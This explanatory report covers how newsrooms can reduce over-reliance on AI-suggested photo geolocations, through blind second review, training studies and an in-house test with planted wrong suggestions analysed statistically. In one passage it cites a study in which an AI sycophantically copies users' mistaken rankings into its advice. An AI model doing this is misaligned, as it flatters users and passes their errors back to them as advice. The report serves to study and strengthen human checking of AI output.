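A more accurate model can be the safer choice even if verifiers catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an older model gives the wrong location 10% of the time and a newer one 2% of the time. If verifiers caught none of the newer model's mistakes, 2% of their locations would be wrong. The older model would be safer only if they caught more than 80% of its mistakes.

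### What a second person adds

A second reviewer might catch errors that experience doesn't prevent. Research on face identification supports this. In a study reported by UNSW (2018), individual accuracy ranged from about 50%, near chance, to 100%. Combining several examiners' opinions was more accurate than relying on one, and combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm was more accurate still.

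Combining two separate judgements is different from letting one influence the other, so that last result does not by itself support showing the AI's suggested place to the reviewer. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a third party could then combine the two. They also cite research in which people matched faces better when working in pairs, but the stronger partner's ability could explain the improvement.

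Independent review also fits the basic principle of open-source work, described in the Reuters Institute article, that verification should be transparent and reproducible no matter who performs it. A model's answer doesn't meet this standard by itself, because it can change with the wording of the prompt. A location meets the standard if a second person starts with the same photograph and reaches the same street from public evidence.

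A second reviewer who sees the proposed place before examining the photograph is checking a suggestion instead of locating the image independently. They can compare the roofline in the photograph with the one in street-level imagery, and this may be enough when the match is detailed. If the match is loose, they face the same temptation as the first verifier to accept the model's suggestion, and their colleague's approval adds to it.

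McDermott, Koenig and Murray (2021), in *Open Source Information's Blind Spots*, address human and machine bias in international criminal investigations. According to Citizen Evidence Lab's *Guide To Conducting Effective Online Inquiries (Part One)* (2021), they warn that investigators who build an inquiry around a predetermined hypothesis can overlook or dismiss material that doesn't fit it. A place name on a review request is such a hypothesis, whether a model or a colleague suggested it.

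Pagani-Cesa notes that the Berkeley Protocol, which sets international standards for open-source investigations in legal cases, also raises awareness of bias. Awareness helps but may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail and still followed it. A review procedure can hide the AI's suggestion from reviewers instead of relying on them to resist it.

### Keeping the place out of sight

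Forensic scientists have faced this problem longer than newsrooms have. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a test by the psychologist Itiel Dror in which most of the fingerprint examiners changed their minds about a comparison. At the time, forensic laboratories rarely accounted for bias.

One response, called linear sequential unmasking, is to control the order in which examiners receive information. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and any later change to those notes stays on the record. This prevents the suspect's print from determining what the examiner finds in a smudged crime-scene print.

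For geolocation, the second reviewer could start with the original image or video, without seeing any proposed location. They would record the visible clues, the places those clues fit and how precise a location they support. They could then search for the location themselves or test the first verifier's answer. If they change their mind, the file should show what new evidence persuaded them.

The caption, the file name or an arrow pointing to a church tower can reveal the suggested location to a reviewer who is meant to be blind to it. The reviewer also shouldn't use the same model as the first verifier, since it may repeat the same mistake. The choice of reviewer can be a clue too, because a desk's Aleppo specialist who is sent a photograph will guess that someone thinks it shows Aleppo. The desk could mix the photograph with others from elsewhere, or ask for local knowledge only after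 someone else has finished the blind review.

No one seems to have tested blind second review on AI-proposed locations. The best support for it comes from the experiment on criminal cases, in which people judged more accurately before they saw the AI's wrong assessment but lost most of that advantage after seeing it. The reviewer's first answer therefore needs to stay in the file.

A second location check can't show that footage is genuine. The Reuters Institute article describes a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, Iran. Some investigators matched the buildings, but specialists in AI detection found signs of possible manipulation.

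### What blind review costs

No published figures show how much staff time blind review of locations takes, but a full blind review could double the work. According to the Reuters Institute article, AI already appeals partly because budgets are limited and there is so much footage. Few newsrooms could afford to locate everything twice.

An invented example illustrates the trade-off between showing reviewers the proposed location and withholding it. Suppose a newsroom has 100 proposed locations, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who is shown the proposal takes 15 minutes per location and approves 95% of the right locations and 60% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who isn't shown it takes two hours per location, reaches the same place for 60% of the right locations, and independently makes the same mistake for 3% of the wrong ones.

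| | Reviewer sees the place | Reviewer works blind |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 25 hours | 200 hours |
| Right locations confirmed | 76 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Wrong locations confirmed | 12 of 20 | 0.6 of 20 on average |
| Confirmed locations that are right | 86% | 99% |

Blind review takes 175 more hours and stops about 11 more wrong locations, which is roughly 15 hours for each one. If only two of the 100 locations were wrong, stopping each additional error would take more than 150 hours. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often the first verifier accepts a wrong location.

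The blind reviewer also fails to confirm 32 correct locations, usually because the picture is too difficult, which doesn't refute them. The newsroom then has to compare the evidence, which takes more time. If the two people name different places, it needs to find a feature that distinguishes the places, and averaging their answers or deferring to the senior person won't do that.

Blind review seems most worthwhile when an error would be serious and the visible match is weak. Examples include a video that would link a military unit to a killing, or a proposed correction that would discredit real evidence of an atrocity. Blind review is also useful in legal cases, because investigators may have to explain in court how they reached their conclusion. Another reason to ask for it is that the verifier dropped a different first guess after reading the model's answer.

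Experience helps much less when a photograph and a street-level view share several distinctive details, because an ordinary reviewer can confirm the match in minutes.

An option between the two takes less work. The first verifier could give the reviewer three plausible places, including the proposed one, in random order and without saying which came from the AI. The reviewer would compare each with the photograph and could reject all three. This avoids most of the search, but it hides the AI's suggestion only if the alternatives are realistic. For the imaginary protest photograph, Brussels and Lille would be useful alternatives to Paris, but Cairo and Tokyo would make Paris the obvious choice.

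## Training verifiers and testing whether it worked

An editor can hide an AI-proposed location from a second reviewer, but the first verifier usually sees it. Training is meant to help that verifier handle the suggestion better. A newsroom can warn its staff that AI makes mistakes, let them practise on tasks where the AI is wrong, teach them about biased thinking in general, or have them locate photographs without AI. None of the studies below tested training on AI-proposed locations. Their participants were pupils, students, doctors and people running simulated machines.

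### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

A warning should help people who accept wrong answers because they don't realise the AI can be wrong. Most verifiers already know it can, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew the same about their automated aid.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people simulated AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse partway through. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The instruction didn't improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to a summary by TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project.

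A longer explanation may not do much better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian school students solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction.

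| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right choice, across all suggestions | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The difference in accepting wrong suggestions could easily be due to chance, but the increase in rejecting correct ones was statistically significant. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that students who read the full text made slightly worse choices overall. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

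Some warnings seem to help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which people did better after they learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system. They may have benefited because they had something to check the system against, whereas someone classifying an image can often only look at it again. So "open street-level imagery before you accept the town" is probably a better instruction for a verifier than "be sceptical".

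### Practising on the AI's mistakes

People who have been misled by a machine may check it more carefully than people who have only heard that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

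All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure seems to have made the first group more watchful than the warning had.

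The training didn't protect the students from a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the training included wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

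Trainers should include both kinds of error in practice sessions. In some exercises, the model could name the wrong town, so that verifiers practise catching errors of commission. In others, it could name a plausible region but miss a licence plate that rules it out, which would test for errors of omission. Feedback should show the true location and the check that would have revealed the mistake.

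Verifiers also need practice interpreting the evidence. On earlier faults, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at every reading needed to prove the aid wrong. This complicates Skitka's conclusion that people make such errors because they don't look at the other evidence. A verifier could likewise open the right satellite image and still see the rooflines the model led them to expect.

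*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with these results if "prevented" means eliminated, because practice reduced one kind of error considerably, but some trained students still made it.

### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy courses usually explain how models work and give students practice in using them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed faulty answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, and revised it if the answer was poor. Two days later, they and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot. For half the problems, the suggested prompt left out information the chatbot needed.

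The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their final marks were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

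This result is more encouraging than the Estonian one, perhaps because the pupils practised what they were supposed to do. But the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, which is the habit a verifier needs most.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training in prompting and AI literacy. After the training, the AI copied users' mistaken rankings less often, but their errors still ended up in its advice. Verifiers who learn not to write "I think this is Aleppo" may similarly get better answers that still reflect some of their mistakes.

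Even a long course leaves people vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

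Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Both averages include three cases where both groups got unaltered advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have prevented some mistakes, but it clearly didn't prevent all of them.

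### Teaching people about anchoring

General training against bias teaches people to recognise a pattern in their own thinking and counter it, for example by considering other starting points. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a half-hour video and a detective game that took about an hour. Both explained several biases and how to reduce them, and the game also gave players practice and personal feedback. A US intelligence research agency funded the work because these biases affect analysts.

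The researchers measured each bias before training, immediately afterwards, and again two or three months later. The table shows how much bias fell in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one:

| Bias | Training | Immediately after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Game | 0.70 | 0.63 (12 weeks) |
| Anchoring | Video | 0.80 | 0.66 (12 weeks) |
| Confirmation bias | Game | 1.09 | 0.58 (8 weeks) |
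| Confirmation bias | Video | 0.38 | 0.26 (8 weeks) |

A video reduced anchoring as well as a game did, and most of the effect lasted three months. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game* also found that both a game and an ordinary slideshow reduced bias immediately. The game was clearly better at reducing confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Verifiers risk this bias when they check only the clues a model lists.

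Everyone in the study by Morewedge and colleagues received training, so part of the improvement could come from taking similar tests repeatedly. A later experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, had an untrained comparison group. Graduate business students judged a case in which the reckless choice was to go ahead with a race. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to make that choice, and the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11.

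These results suggest that an hour of general training is worthwhile, but it's unclear how well it would carry over to judging locations suggested by AI. In a classic anchoring exercise, the first number is irrelevant, so people should ignore it. But an AI's suggestion is often useful, so a verifier who learned to discount every starting point would throw away good suggestions. Verifiers need to learn to name another place that fits the clues and look for a feature that distinguishes the two.

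### Lateral reading and click restraint

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it. Click restraint means looking over the search results before opening one. Professional fact-checkers do both, while students and even historians often stay on the page and judge it by its appearance. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Click Restraint* lesson explains that people often open the first result because sorting through the list takes time or they assume the first result is the most trustworthy.

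Lateral reading can be taught. Only 3 of 87 students left the original site to consult another source before taking an online college course of four one-hour modules, and 67 did so afterwards. The study had no comparison group, but practice with the test alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. *The Evidence*, a self-evaluation by the Canadian school programme CTRL-F, reports that pupils used lateral reading just as much six weeks after the programme ended.

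These habits are useful for reverse image search, where the first result may repeat a false caption. They also help when a chatbot cites a page, because the verifier can open it and find out who published the picture. They are less useful when the model infers a location from roofs and road markings, since there is no publisher to investigate. A verifier can apply the same restraint by writing down two or three candidate places before opening a map of the place the model suggested, but nobody seems to have tested this.

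### Practising without AI

Locating photographs without help keeps verifiers' skills in use. It also shows them how good they are, which should help them decide when to disagree with a model. There is little direct evidence that such practice prevents errors, but some studies have examined what happens to people who get used to help and then lose it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study presented at a conference in 2026, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with an AI and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

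Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when people had the AI's help. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. Nearly all of that drop came from fake items they failed to spot.

The starting figure for this decline came from the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the AI, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as "compared to before the study started". People's accuracy at the beginning of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance.

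The study gives good reason to doubt that people learned to spot fakes from these conversations, but only weak evidence that they lost the ability. They may have been tired by the end of each session. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom could also explain part of the decline. The researchers removed the items that the AI got wrong, so the study can't show how often people would have accepted the AI's mistakes.

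*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* compared people who classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors with people who always worked alone. When the AI's advice stopped, the 100 people who had used it made fewer errors than before, but still significantly more than the 99 who had never had help. A trainee who learns geolocation from a model could similarly absorb its mistakes and wrongly believe, for example, that a certain roadside post is found only in Germany.

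In the MIT study, people whose AI asked more guiding questions also tended to do better alone afterwards. This was only a correlation, and the researchers examined many strategies, so it needs a proper test. A trainer could still try having the model ask "What side of the road are the cars on?" and withhold its own answer until the trainee has named a place.

### Courses for open-source investigators

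Hunter's post about the Donetsk photograph and Dekens's checklist already warn investigators about locations suggested by AI, but they offer little practice in checking them, because readers know in advance that the answer in the example is wrong.

None of the studies above evaluated a course for open-source investigators. A course provider could test one by giving students photographs with a mix of right and wrong AI suggestions before and after the course. Feedback forms wouldn't be enough, because the Estonian students felt better informed without making better choices, and Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire answers didn't predict how they used the chatbot.

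### A test a newsroom can run

A newsroom can test whether its staff rely too much on AI-proposed locations by mixing wrong suggestions with correct ones. The same test can show whether it helps staff to guess before they see the suggestion. The newsroom needs photographs that aren't online and whose locations it knows for certain, such as pictures staff have taken. For each one, an editor saves a suggested place and a list of clues. The wrong suggestions should come from models' real mistakes where possible, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

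A radiology experiment offers a useful template for testing verifiers. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

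Ten verifiers could each do the same with 50 photographs. At ten minutes per photograph, this would take each person a little over eight hours, which could be spread over several weeks. After each person's first ten photographs, the editor randomly assigns half of the rest to "AI first" and half to "own guess first", with six wrong suggestions in each half. Each photograph should be "AI first" for some people and "own guess first" for others, so that the hard ones don't all end up in the same condition.

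The editor should decide in advance what to record:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the final answer is within, say, 1 km of the suggested place |
| Checks | Which maps, street-level images and searches the verifier opened before answering |
| Time | Minutes from opening the photograph to the final answer |
| Final error | Distance in kilometres between the final answer and the true location |

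The median final error is more informative than the average. If five answers miss by 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3 and 8,000 km, the median is 1 km, but the average is about 1,600 km even though four of the answers were close.

Staff should know that some suggestions will be wrong, but not which ones or how many. The editor should never plant errors in live stories. The warning and the 30% error rate may both make staff more careful than usual, so the test could underestimate how often they accept wrong locations at work. Staff who have just practiced guessing before they see the AI's suggestion may also start guessing silently on the "AI first" photographs, which would make the difference between the two orders look smaller than it is.

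A newsroom could evaluate a training course by randomly choosing half of its staff to take the course before a test and the other half to take it afterwards. The newsroom should repeat the test a few months later to see whether any improvement lasts, using new photographs each time.

### Working through a result

Suppose the ten verifiers make 60 decisions about wrong suggestions in each order. They accept 24 (40%) when they see the AI's answer first and 15 (25%) when they guess first. The difference of 15 percentage points looks like a substantial benefit.

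The uncertainty in that difference depends on the number of decisions:

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 60 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from roughly −2 to +32 points. Guessing first might prevent about four-fifths of the errors made in the "AI first" order (32 of the 40 points), or it might do nothing or cause slight harm. The test is inconclusive, so a newsroom could reasonably keep guessing first while it collects more data. It would need about 150 wrong suggestions in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

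This calculation treats the 120 decisions as if 120 different people had made them. Some verifiers trust the model more than others. If ten people had worked only in the "AI first" order and another ten only in the "own guess first" order, one group might have contained more of the trusting ones by chance. Statisticians correct for this as they do for AI judges with correlated errors. With six decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, they would divide the number of decisions by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. The 60 decisions in each group would then count as only 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about −8 to +38 points.

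Having everyone work in both orders reduces this problem. A verifier who accepts every suggestion adds six acceptances to each side of the comparison, so the difference doesn't change. But guessing first may help some people more than others, so the newsroom should calculate the difference for each verifier and check how much those ten numbers vary. Researchers with more data can use a statistical model that groups decisions by person, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did for 20 trainee doctors.

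### Counting correct suggestions that people reject

The test must also count how often people reject correct suggestions, because a verifier who rejected every AI-proposed location would get a perfect score on the planted errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans and drafts in three of five tasks, then counted both the errors people missed and the times they found fault with error-free work.

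In the newsroom's test, there are 140 correct suggestions in each order, leaving aside the first ten photographs. Suppose the results are:

| | AI first | Own guess first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 24 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 14 of 140 | 35 of 140 |
| Right choices in total | 162 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

Guessing first led people to accept nine fewer wrong suggestions but reject 21 more correct ones. Their d′, the measure *GeoContext* uses for how well models tell right suggestions from wrong ones, fell from 1.53 to 1.35. Guessing first had therefore mainly made them more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

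Guessing first could still be worthwhile. Rejecting a correct location may only add an hour of work, while accepting a wrong one could discredit genuine footage of an attack. But the benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong about 10% of photographs in everyday work, 1,000 suggestions would include 100 wrong ones and 900 correct ones. At the rates in the table, guessing first would prevent 15 wrong acceptances and cause 135 extra rejections of correct suggestions, or nine for every wrong acceptance prevented.
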